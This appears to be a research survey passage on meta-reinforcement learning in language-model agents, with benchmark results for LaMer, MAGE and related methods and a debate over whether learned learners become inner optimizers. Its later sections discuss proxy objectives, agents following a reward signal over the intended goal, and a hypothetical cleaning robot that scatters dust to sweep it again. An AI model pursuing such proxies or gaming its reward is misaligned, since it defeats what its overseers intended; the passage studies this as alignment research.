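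Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, three attempts at each level of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With a plain prompt, it solved 6.8 percent of levels on the first attempt and 12.9 percent within three. They also tried Reflexion, a method in which the model comments on each failed attempt and reads its comments before the next one. With Reflexion, it solved 6.4 percent on the first attempt and 12.1 percent within three, so reading its own comments didn't help.

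The same model did better in *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where it could reason at length before acting. With Reflexion, it solved 44 percent of Sokoban levels, although this test also differed in other ways. In tic-tac-toe against a search program, Reflexion raised its success rate from 4 to 24 percent. An untrained model can apparently use its earlier attempts in some games but not in others. Neither group tested a much larger model in this way.

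### Rewarding one attempt or several

Suppose a prize is behind one of five doors and stays there for three attempts. In each attempt, the agent can either open one door or use the whole attempt to read a note that identifies the right door.

Ordinary training on many environments rewards each attempt separately and starts each one with an empty context. Under this setup, opening a door earns an average reward of 0.2 and reading the note earns nothing, so the agent learns to ignore the note no matter how many buildings it trains in.

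Meta-RL training keeps the memory between attempts and rewards the whole trial. If the trial ends as soon as the agent finds the prize, and each further attempt multiplies the reward by 0.6, then trying three different doors earns

$$0.2 \times (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.392 .$$

If the agent reads the note first, it is guaranteed to succeed on the second attempt, which earns 0.6. It now has a reason to give up its first attempt for the information in the note.

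In an intermediate arrangement, the agent keeps its memory between attempts, but training credits its actions only with reward from the same attempt. Training would then teach the agent not to reopen a door it has already tried, because skipping that door helps in the current attempt. It still wouldn't teach the agent to read the note, because the benefit comes in a later attempt.

Ordinary training can also reward exploration within a single episode, without separate attempts. If the episode leaves enough time to read the note and then open a door, reading first earns 1 and guessing earns 0.2. Many language-model agents work through episodes with dozens of steps, so ordinary training could produce an inner loop in them even if nobody calls it meta-RL. For this to happen, the environment must hide something that the agent can discover in time to use.

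The example also separates two kinds of improvement. *Transfer* is doing better on the first attempt at an unfamiliar task because of what training put into the weights. *Within-task learning* is doing better on later attempts because of what happened in earlier ones, and only this kind is evidence that the agent has learned a procedure for learning.

### LaMer

In LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues, a trial consists of up to three episodes from the same starting position and ends early if one succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next episode's context contains the earlier attempts and the reflections.

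For an action at step $t$ of episode $n$, training uses the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the same episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a later episode, and $N$ is the number of episodes. Ordinary training uses only the first term. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later episodes count, and Jiang and colleagues normally set it to 0.6. In the example with the doors, reading the note pays off only if the factor is above about 0.27. The reward from the next episode also trains the reflections, so the model can learn to write more useful ones.

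The LaMer experiments trained Qwen3-4B separately on Sokoban, MineSweeper, Webshop (a simulated online shop) and ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). The main comparison was with GiGPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. For each task, GiGPO used 24 independent episodes and LaMer used 8 trials of three episodes each, the same total. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another.

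This table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Game | Attempts allowed | Reflexion, untrained | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 6.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 9.8 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban | 3 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 5.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | 2 | 7.2 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| MineSweeper | 3 | 9.8 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
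| Webshop | 1 | 2.7 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Webshop | 2 | 3.3 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| Webshop | 3 | 3.5 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but much better by the second, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early reward for information. A $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, while 0.6 worked best in the other two games.

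Sokoban, by contrast, has no hidden task, and a perfect player would need only one attempt. Later attempts probably help because the model can correct its planning mistakes. This ability is useful, but it isn't the kind of inference the Bayes-adaptive theory describes.

Jiang and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. In MineSweeper, LaMer rose from 47.7 percent on the first attempt to 65.6 percent within three attempts, and GiGPO rose from 39.1 to 42.2 percent. In Sokoban, LaMer finished 14 points ahead, but most of that advantage came from better initial play, since it already led by nearly 12 points on the first attempt.

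### Luck and learning in cumulative scores

These percentages count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they can rise when an agent varies its choices, even if it learns nothing. An agent that forgets everything and opens one of the five doors at random finds the prize 20 percent of the time on its first attempt and 49 percent of the time within three. An agent that always opens the same door also learns nothing, but its score stays at 20 percent.

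More varied play could account for part of LaMer's advantage. Jiang and colleagues measured this and found that ordinary training made the model repeat itself, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety. If all MineSweeper boards were equally hard, independent attempts at LaMer's first-attempt success rate would solve 82 percent of them within three tries, more than the 74 percent LaMer achieved. Real boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would solve fewer than 82 percent, but nobody knows how many fewer.

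In a control that reduces this doubt, Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO agent the same memory of attempts and reflections that LaMer has. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9 percent in Sokoban and 60.4 percent in MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 percent in Webshop. LaMer was still 8 to 15 points ahead, so access to memory can't explain the difference. However, GiGPO had never trained with such a memory in its context.

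The more direct control would wipe the trained LaMer agent's memory between attempts. If its cumulative score stayed the same, variation would explain the whole rise, and if it dropped, the agent must have been using its memory. Jiang and colleagues don't report this test, but they did train versions with different kinds of memory. In Sokoban, an agent that kept only reflections reached 56.4 percent, while one that kept only the record of past moves reached 34.8 percent, less than ordinary training achieved. The memory's contents evidently matter, but each version was trained separately, so the comparison can't show how much a trained agent relies on its memory.

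The reflections may not reveal the procedure the agent follows, so using them as evidence for claim (b) calls for caution. In a sample from MineSweeper, the agent plans to open cells that don't touch any revealed cell, then recommends a cell because it touches a revealed number. One can't infer the agent's method from such a text, though it may still help the next attempt.

### Harder and unfamiliar tasks

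Jiang and colleagues also tested the trained agents on Sokoban levels with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines. Both agents got worse as the difficulty rose, and LaMer stayed ahead throughout. On the hardest settings its lead was about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

In ALFWorld, they trained on four types of chore and held out two:

| Training | Cool an object and put it away | Find two objects and put them away |
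|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| LaMer | 81.0 | 50.2 |

The training chores included heating an object and putting it away, so the held-out chores were fairly similar. LaMer's lead was about as large on some of the training chores, such as cleaning an object, where it scored 90.2 percent against 67.9. The held-out results are good evidence that the advantage carries over to similar tasks, but because they aren't split by attempt, they don't show whether it comes from first attempts or from learning after a failure.

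### MAGE

Yang and colleagues changed the objective and added opponents. In their method, MAGE, the reward for each attempt is its improvement over the previous one:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0 .$$

The earlier attempts' rewards cancel when summed over a trial, leaving only the last attempt's reward, so the agent can use its early attempts entirely for exploration. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. Yang and colleagues discount later attempts by a factor of 0.6, so actions in the first attempt still receive credit for 40 percent of that attempt's reward.

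The agent faced the same opponent for a whole trial, and part of the hidden task was to work out from earlier games what kind of player that opponent was. In tic-tac-toe, the agent trained against search programs, players that favoured certain patterns, and random players. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it trained against cautious, aggressive and intermediate players.

The scores again count any success so far. They come from the end of trials that could be longer than the three attempts used in training, with ten in ALFWorld:

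| Method | Kuhn poker | Tic-tac-toe | ALFWorld | Sokoban | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, untrained | 64.8 | 24.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 3.9 |
| GiGPO | 65.6 | 41.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 59.4 | 60.2 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 65.6 | 67.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

Every figure in this table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each test had 128 trials. If so, MAGE beat LaMer by two trials in ALFWorld and nine in tic-tac-toe, and either difference could be due to chance. In Kuhn poker, MAGE beat the untrained model by a single trial, so that game provides no evidence of learned adaptation. The WebShop difference is much too large to be due to chance.

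MAGE solved 66.4 percent of WebShop tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the fifth. But if the tasks were equally hard, independent attempts with a 66.4 percent chance of success would also solve more than 99 percent of them within five attempts. MAGE may well have learned from its failures, but these success rates alone don't show that it did.

The two groups also got conflicting results for LaMer. Jiang and colleagues found that it clearly beat GiGPO in Sokoban and WebShop, but in Yang and colleagues' tests it did worse than GiGPO in both. When Yang's group trained with a LaMer-style reward in WebShop, the success rate rose by only about 0.8 points over the attempts, compared with 21 points in the original experiment. So far, the size of LaMer's benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup. The groups used different reasoning settings and test lengths, and it isn't clear which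 difference matters.

Another of MAGE's controls corresponds to the intermediate arrangement, in which the agent remembers past attempts but its early actions are not rewarded for success in later ones. This agent also improved over its attempts but finished with lower average scores. Training with past attempts in the context thus appears to account for part of the improvement, and rewarding early actions for later success adds to it.

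On unfamiliar variants of the shopping tasks, MAGE solved 96.1 percent and GiGPO solved 68.8 percent. After training on Sokoban levels with two boxes, MAGE solved 46.1 percent of levels with three. Yang and colleagues also compared training against one tic-tac-toe opponent with training against several. The agent trained against one did slightly better against that kind of opponent, but the agent trained against several needed fewer attempts to succeed against a stronger search program. This suggests that variety speeds up within-task learning, but the evidence is weak because success against the stronger program meant a draw, which a careful player can always force without knowing anything about the opponent.

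### From 1 to 256 environments

LaMer and MAGE trained on many levels or opponents within one game at a time. Other researchers have varied the number of environments, though for a different purpose.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 small environments for training language models to reason. Each has one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. The model might have to sort a list, fill in a Sudoku grid, compute an integral, or find a route that visits every point of a network once. Checking an answer is often much easier than solving the problem. For example, the environment makes an integration problem by generating a function and differentiating it, then checks the model's answer by differentiating that too.

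Every environment starts with its easiest problems and moves up a level when the model gets at least 90 percent of those at the highest level so far right. It draws problems from the four highest levels reached. When Zeng and colleagues instead used one fixed range of difficulty for 256 environments, the models did worse, even though the range included every level the adaptive version had reached. AdA's curriculum had a similar benefit.

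The scaling experiment used 50 problems from each of 50 held-out environments as a test. Four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were trained on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments. Each collection contained all the smaller ones, and the training was otherwise identical. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the collection grew.

The kinds of problem made the difference, not the amount of data, because even a single environment generates an unlimited number of problems. But the researchers used only one collection of environments of each size, so the result for a single environment depends on which one they chose.

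In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related limit within a single kind of task, programming. Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little, and performance levelled off early with both sets. With the same total amount of training, adding 20,000 generated problems to the smaller set worked better than using the larger set on most of their programming measures.

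All these tests measure transfer. The model writes one answer to each problem and receives a score, but it can't use that score on another attempt, and the next problem starts afresh. The prompt also states the rules in full, so the model has nothing to discover by acting. It therefore doesn't need an inner loop, just as an agent doesn't need one for the bandit that displays its payout rate.

A model can still try a possible answer, find an error and start again within its own reasoning. Zeng and colleagues expect their problems to encourage this habit. Such self-correction might count as adaptation within a single long episode, but the model gets no new information from outside. The experiment also didn't measure whether self-correction increased with the number of environments.

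### From 50 to 85 sets of tools

In *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent interacts with its environment. A program builds simulated services, such as shops, travel agencies and office software, each with a database and tools for reading and changing it. Other programs test and repair every service before use. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools.

Qwen3 models first learned to imitate 1,622 recorded conversations, then trained on 953 more with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on how closely the agent's tool calls matched a reference solution and whether the database ended up in the right state, with a penalty for too many calls.

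Xu and colleagues repeated the training with 50 and 75 randomly chosen environments. Scores on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns of conversation, rose with the number of environments for all three model sizes. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than that from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns.

That interpretation is doubtful because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so even a steady gain per environment would have produced a smaller improvement in the second step. It is also unclear whether the smaller collections came with fewer training conversations. If they did, some of the benefit could come from more practice.

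Comparisons between projects show that the count alone predicts little. These are the scores on the same test for two models from other projects as well as Xu and colleagues' own:

| Project | Environments | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| AWM | 526 | 40.8 | 42.3 |

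The project with the most environments had the smallest improvement, but the projects differed in many other ways, including the quality of their environments and their training methods.

EnvFactory's results don't isolate within-task learning either. An agent may use what it learns from one tool call in the next, but the score measures only whether it handled the conversation correctly, so a better score could come from knowing more about tools in general. For the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly 11 of the 15 points gained also came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began.

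### Different rules and hidden rules

In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for expecting more from such training. They distinguish three things that researchers often call "environment scaling": collecting more records of the same tasks, adding new goals under the same rules, and adding environments with new rules. The rules determine which actions are available, what they do, and what the agent observes. New Sokoban levels are new tasks by this standard, because boxes move the same way in all of them.

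Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent learns to adapt to unfamiliar environments only by encountering new rules in training. A fixed strategy fails when the rules change, so the agent has to work out the new ones by interacting with the environment. They count two environments as different only if some way of acting would lead to different observations or feedback, so changes in the code that an agent could never notice don't count.

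This definition excludes superficial variety, but an agent may not need to learn even in environments that meet it. Two services can behave differently and offer different tools but describe those tools completely in the prompt, so the agent can tell which one it is in before it acts. A large collection of environments favours an inner loop when their rules differ in ways that the agent can't read in the prompt.

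### The experiment still missing

LaMer and MAGE measured performance over repeated attempts but trained on one game at a time, while RLVE varied the number of environments but allowed only one answer. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how within-task learning over repeated attempts changes with the number of training environments.

Such an experiment would train copies of one language model on, say, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 environments, with the same total amount of training. It would then freeze the weights and give each copy several attempts at tasks in unseen environments whose rules it has to discover. Let $S_k(N)$ be the share of tasks that the agent solves on attempt $k$ itself, after training on $N$ environments, with $N = 0$ for the model before this training. With $K$ attempts per task, the quantity of interest is

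$$L(N) = \left[ S_K(N) - S_1(N) \right] - \left[ S_K(0) - S_1(0) \right].$$

The agent has to make all $K$ attempts at every task, even after it succeeds. An agent whose memory is wiped before each attempt would then average $S_1$ on every attempt, so repeated luck can't raise $L$. The second bracket removes the improvement the language model could already make.

Suppose the untrained model solves 20 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 25 percent on the third. If training raises first-attempt success to 50 percent and third-attempt success to 55 percent, $L$ is zero, and all the benefit is transfer. If training instead leaves first-attempt success at 20 percent and raises third-attempt success to 60 percent, $L$ is 35 points, and this second agent is the better learner of the two.

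High first-attempt scores could hide learning by leaving little room for improvement, so the test needs tasks that no agent can reliably solve at first. Bauer and colleagues' task with three spheres is a good example. The experiment should also compare training that rewards each attempt separately with training that rewards the whole trial. If $L$ grew with the number of environments only when the whole trial was rewarded, variety alone would not be enough to produce a better learner.

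## The conceptual dispute: is a learned reinforcement learner an inner optimizer?

Claim (c), that the learned procedure searches for whatever scores well on an objective of its own, would remain open even if that experiment showed that agents trained on more environments learn faster within a task. Researchers have argued about the claim since 2019, and much of the disagreement is over what should count as a search.

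### Why varied tasks might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied environments to favour inner optimizers, and they sketched a small model to show why. It measures effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The outer loop has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to particular situations, or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching by itself in whatever situation it meets. If there are $N$ situations and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to stretch over all of them, while the network's own search goes entirely into the present one. Each situation then gets

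$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this total largest. With $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, values chosen purely for illustration, the result is:

| Situations | Best $x$ | Bits from tuning | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 situations, a built-in search hardly helps. With 200, the outer loop does best to put everything into it.

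Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may produce a search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a very short description of a complicated policy. A route through a maze with 100,000 two-way junctions takes 100,000 bits to write out, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze fits into a few hundred characters. If the pressure towards short descriptions were strong enough, training on even a single maze might therefore produce a search. They expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary a lot but one high-level strategy always works, as in chess but not in tic-tac-toe, which needs only a few simple rules.

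They also list forces that make a search less likely. A penalty on running time favours responses worked out in advance. A search may also be useless until most of its parts are in place, so an outer loop that improves the network in small steps might never reach it. Memory, however, makes a search more likely, because the network can spread a long computation over many steps.

Even on its own assumptions, the model supports only claim (a), adaptation, because it counts any narrowing of the options within a situation towards $x$. A network that tallies payouts and pulls the arm with the better record narrows its options without searching. The argument from length has the same gap, since a short algorithm need not involve search. Ridge regression, the general rule that prediction networks adopted when they had too many tasks to memorize, is short, but it can be written as a single formula.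 $N$ is also only the number of training tasks that need different policies. Where one shortcut works everywhere, as in Fang and Rajan's open grids, $N$ is close to 1 however many grids there are.

### The 2020 exchange

In a very popular 2020 post on an online AI alignment forum, Adam Scholl wrote up an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick said his group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and found that a second, unplanned learning algorithm had appeared inside them. A network with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks seemed to be enough to produce it. Scholl took this as a fairly clear case of an inner optimizer and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce them.

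Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result was basic theory, since any good policy for a bandit has to depend on what the agent has seen, just as a network that plays Pong has to look at where the ball is. He was happy to call such a policy a learning algorithm, but it bothered him that readers were changing their minds because of the result. If "inner optimizer" means that the weights encode a search, he argued, the experiments were roughly no evidence at all, since they only measured behaviour. If it means that a policy adapts without weight changes, he argued that no experiment was needed, because any intelligent system trained this way would qualify.

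Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, had upvoted the post but agreed with Shah that it contained no new evidence for inner optimizers, because it didn't bear on the internal structure of the networks. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the paper, which had named these networks as the closest that existing research had come to producing inner optimizers. But the two statements are compatible, because the networks had the features that the paper expected to favour a search, such as memory and varied tasks, but nobody had shown that they contained one.

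Scholl also pointed out that the DeepMind researchers were surprised despite knowing machine learning well, and that their two-step task experiment seemed to show look-ahead planning. Scholl couldn't imagine how the RL² agent found its way through mazes without something one could reasonably call search. The two-step result is weak evidence of planning, because a fixed rule can produce the same choices. The researchers recorded only how long the agent took in the mazes, which doesn't settle whether it was searching.

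Other participants argued about how sophisticated the learned procedure was. One suggested that it was a crude heuristic of mostly picking the image that had recently brought the most reward and occasionally picking at random. Another answered that the networks do something better, amortized Bayesian inference, with the sufficient statistics of the problem in their activations. Later comparisons with exact solutions largely support the second description for behaviour on familiar tasks. But this dispute was about claim (b), and a network that holds excellent statistics can still apply a very simple decision rule to them.

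Shah was right that the experiments provided no evidence about search, but "basic theory" understates what they showed. Training can miss the best policy, as it did in Alchemy, so the 2016 and 2018 results added some information about how readily an outer learning loop produces an inner one on small problems.

The exchange also raised the question of why training would build a second learner when the programmers had already supplied one. Hubinger answered that the outer loop can change the weights only after the network has acted, so if a good action depends on some computation, the network has to do that computation itself. A critic replied that a programmer could update the weights after every step, and then the weights could store anything the memory carries forward. A better answer is probably that weights are poorly suited to storing this information, because a gradient step moves them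 slightly in whatever direction looks best locally, whereas a tally held in activations can change as much as the evidence warrants. Neither Hubinger's answer nor this one requires the second learner to search.

### Search and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had already proposed a distinction that explains much of the confusion. *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process tries out candidates, gets a score for each, and finally outputs one. Only the final output matters, so trying a bad candidate wastes only time. A *control* process gets a single run, so every action matters. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several paths and keep the best, so it has to correct its course as it flies.

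A thermostat is a very simple controller. It has a target temperature and a way of moving towards it, but it never compares options. A guided missile may also keep a rough model of where its target is, yet still calculate its course from a formula. A chess program is a controller with selection inside. Each move in the real game is final, and the program chooses it by trying out many moves internally. Demski notes that this is the best known way to build a powerful controller.

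He classes the multi-armed bandit as a control problem, because the agent has to live with the result of every pull. The networks Scholl described are therefore controllers, and the frozen-weights test is enough to show this, since whether a system is a controller depends on how effectively it steers its surroundings. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection, which depends on what happens inside the system. So people who said that learned reinforcement learners obviously optimize and people who said there was no evidence of it could both be right.

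Demski doesn't think it is obvious that the narrower definition is the one that matters for safety, because a capable controller could push hard towards the wrong target without any internal search. He suspects that such a controller would be less likely to plan a betrayal, which seems to require explicit reasoning about consequences, but he says nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident. He also admits that the distinction is rough. Evolution, for example, clearly selects among organisms, yet each of them lives or dies for real.

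The word "learning" is similarly vague, as Demski pointed out during the 2020 debate. Imagine a network that predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts two days. After one wet day it predicts another, which only requires a correct model. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, its predictions improve as the spell goes on, and it starts to look like it is learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good predictor has to pick up each new one from recent days, and it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. There is no obvious point in this progression at which the network comes to contain a second learner. Shah likewise saw a continuum between a very good conditional model and a general-purpose learner.

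### The evolution analogy

The intuition that training will produce inner optimizers draws heavily on the example of evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, follow responses that evolution tuned in advance, but human brains can plan in situations that no ancestor faced. Humans also pursue their own aims and may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example but warn that they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

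Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, examined the evolution analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In his reading, the analogy has three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does the real design work, and the finished inner algorithm is intelligent without the outer one running. He doubts that artificial general intelligence will be developed in a way that fits all three.

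His main argument is that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what trucks look like from every side. It suits learning algorithms poorly because they rest on a few general principles, which people can work out, and take so much compute to run that testing millions of variants is slow. A learning algorithm found by search would also be inefficient. If it needed to sort a list and the programmers didn't know this, it would have to sort by multiplying matrices, although the chip could sort the list directly and far faster.

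Byrnes also argues that it is hard to train a network both to start a task with knowledge and to learn during the task, because the more knowledge it starts with, the less it gains by learning. Later experiments on memorization partly support this, finding that networks that can store their training tasks often stop using their context.

At the time, he saw meta-learning as little more than tuning a few settings in human-designed algorithms. That description fits methods with a hand-written gradient step in the inner loop, but not RL², where programmers supply a generic recurrent network and training produces the learning procedure. However, RL² did worse than hand-designed rules on large bandit problems, roughly as he would predict. He found it hardest to rule out a network that already holds a great deal of knowledge in its weights and can keep learning without changing them. Language-model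 agents come closest to this, although careful measurements have so far found that they learn only a little within a task.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives another argument against the analogy with evolution. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, but when a generation dies, everything it learned is lost, and evolution only slightly shifts the balance of traits. Pope thinks this makes evolution a bad guide to AI training. However, RL² is among the training methods most similar to this process, because the program wipes the agent's memory after every trial and keeps only a small change to the weights. The scale is very different, since an RL² agent takes hundreds or thousands of steps between updates, while an animal takes billions in its lifetime.

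Both objections concern how powerful AI will arise. Neither shows what is inside an agent that researchers have already trained.

### The deflationary argument, step by step

Shah's reply and the theory of amortized inference combine into a stronger argument than either makes alone:

1. When part of a task is hidden, the policy with the highest return depends on the agent's history.
2. Improvement with frozen weights is therefore just what successful training looks like.
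3. The policy needs only a belief from that history, and training can settle in advance which action goes with which belief. The finished network turns a belief into an action and has no need to search.
4. The network has no objective of its own. The only objective is the return that the outer loop maximized, much as the purpose of a bottle cap lies with its designer.
5. So a learned reinforcement learner is no evidence for inner optimizers.

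Step 1 holds whenever the agent can find out something useful in time to act on it, and step 2 follows if one reads "successful" strictly.

Step 3 is true of small problems, where the mapping from beliefs to actions could be stored as a table. In a bandit with two arms and ten pulls, an agent can face 715 different tallies of payouts and blanks. With 100 pulls there are 4.4 million, and with five arms and 100 pulls about 43 trillion. The RL² network of Duan and colleagues did as well as the best rules designed by people on that last problem, but a network with a few hundred recurrent units can't have stored a separate answer for each tally.

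A learned bandit player need not search. UCB1 handles a five-armed bandit by computing a score for each arm with a short formula and comparing the five scores. That comparison could itself count as a search, since it runs over the options and picks the one with the highest explicitly computed score. But an image classifier also computes a score for every label and outputs the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. Excluding classifiers takes a further requirement, perhaps that the system predicts what each option would lead to. A learned bandit player then becomes a borderline case, because its score for an arm is partly a prediction of the payout.

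On another reading of the definition, some transformers would easily qualify. Lin and colleagues' transformer for linear bandits fits a regression by gradient descent, and Hubinger and colleagues count that kind of search through possible weights as optimization. A trained network that worked this way would literally meet the definition of an inner optimizer, but its objective would be an accurate estimate, which makes it very different from an agent that searches for actions to bring about some state of the world.

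The plans that Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent suggest that formulas may not be enough when tasks share no shortcut. That agent had nothing hidden to learn about its levels, whereas the bandit players do learn about their tasks but show no sign of planning. A network can therefore search without learning within a task, or learn without searching. Step 3 is right that adaptation doesn't require search, but it gives no reason to think that training on varied tasks won't produce search as well.

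Step 4 is the weakest. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the outer objective has no further influence on what the agent does once training ends. Whatever steers a frozen agent must be in its weights and inputs. They also distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its *behavioral objective*, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. The objective inferred for a bottle cap is trivial, since it is just to behave like a bottle cap. An agent that drops one lever and settles on another because of a number it reads is different, because its behaviour keeps its direction when the levers change places. We can therefore ask what that behaviour is directed at even if the agent does no internal search.

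The conclusion in step 5 therefore holds for the bandit experiments that started the argument, but it doesn't extend to every agent trained on many tasks.

### What a learned learner would pursue

An agent pursues something, as the term is used here, if its choices keep bringing that thing about when circumstances change. Most of the agents trained on reward also receive their reward as an input, which adds possibilities that a memoryless agent doesn't have.

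A hypothetical agent is trained on tasks with several levers, only one of which gives a reward, and a light flashes with every reward. The agent receives the reward as a number and sees the flash through its camera. After training, an experimenter freezes the weights and separates the two signals, so that lever A produces the number without the flash and lever B produces the flash without the number. An agent that settles on A is following the reward signal, and one that settles on B is following a cue that used to accompany it. An agent that returns to whichever position was rewarded most often during training is following neither. If the rewarded position rarely changed during training, all three agents could have earned the same return, and the outer loop would then have done little to favor any of them.

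The RL² agent that failed on the shifted bandit may be an example of the last kind, since its reward input still worked. So an agent that reads its reward may not always pursue it.

Whether the agent learns to use the reward depends on what varied between its training tasks. In the example of the red doors, suppose the agent reads its reward and every training maze rewards doors. The reward gives the agent no information it couldn't have had beforehand, so training might still produce an agent that heads for red things and keeps doing so when they bring no reward. Now suppose that some trials reward doors, others keys, and others anything red. The best policy has to use the reward to work out which objects are rewarded in the current trial. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, an agent with that policy might try the vase, get no reward, and go to the door. Adding more mazes with the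 same goal wouldn't have this effect, however different their layouts.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which two agents with different objectives behave identically. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. One agent maximizes presses and the other maximizes light. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, which is evidence that the light is what is rewarded. But the outer loop can't use this evidence to choose between the agents, because it selects them by what they do. An agent that learns within the trial could use the delay, and could stop pressing once the lamp was disconnected. It would have a reason to learn this only if some of the buttons in training had failed.

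An agent's reward input is only a measurement, so the agent may follow it without pursuing it for its own sake. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson altered the prediction error that their frozen network received, its choice of lever shifted. The network may have pursued the signal itself, or it may have used the signal as evidence about which lever delivered food. These explanations predict different behaviour if the agent can tell that the signal is broken. An agent that treats the signal as evidence should then discount it, while one that pursues it should carry on. The training tasks matter here too, because if the signal was accurate in every one of them, nothing in training favoured checking it.

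There are also reasons to expect proxies, which are objectives that correlated with the reward in training but differ from it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a proxy saves computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because children also care about avoiding pain, they don't need to make that calculation. The more complicated the environment, the more computation proxies save, and the more proxies there are to choose from. During the 2020 debate, Demski similarly suggested that when an agent's reward is rare, the inner learner might generate faster feedback of its own. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes evolution and markets as slow tests against reality that back up faster kinds of learning.

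A proxy objective is more troublesome in an agent that learns during use. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, this keeps the floor clean. If the robot later finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will. A robot that learns from its attempts could discover this trick once and then get better at it without any change to its weights, whereas a robot with fixed responses would have to stumble on it every time. The learning robot's abilities would carry over to the new situation, but its objective would no longer lead it to keep the floor clean. This could happen with or without an internal search.

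### What evidence would decide

A table, a formula and a search can produce the same choices on familiar tasks, so more scores from the training distribution won't distinguish them, but some changes to the task could. An agent that searches using predicted consequences should adjust when actions start to have different effects, as in the version of the two-step task where common and rare transitions swap. Extra time to compute before acting should also help a search more than a formula that has already produced its answer. The Sokoban agent does solve more levels when given additional internal steps. Neither result would prove that an agent searches, since a well-trained formula could also handle the swap, and any kind of computation may improve with more time.

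Evidence from inside the network would be stronger. A researcher would check whether the network, before acting, represents several candidate actions or plans, a predicted outcome for each, and a score that depends on the outcome. The researcher would then lower the leading candidate's score, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the runner-up wins. The strongest test would be to find the part of the network that represents the objective and replace it. If an agent trained to reach doors then reached keys just as skilfully, by routes it had never taken, it would be very hard to deny that it searches for what scores well on a represented objective. Bush and colleagues changed their agent's plans by intervening inside the network, but they found no separate score to change.

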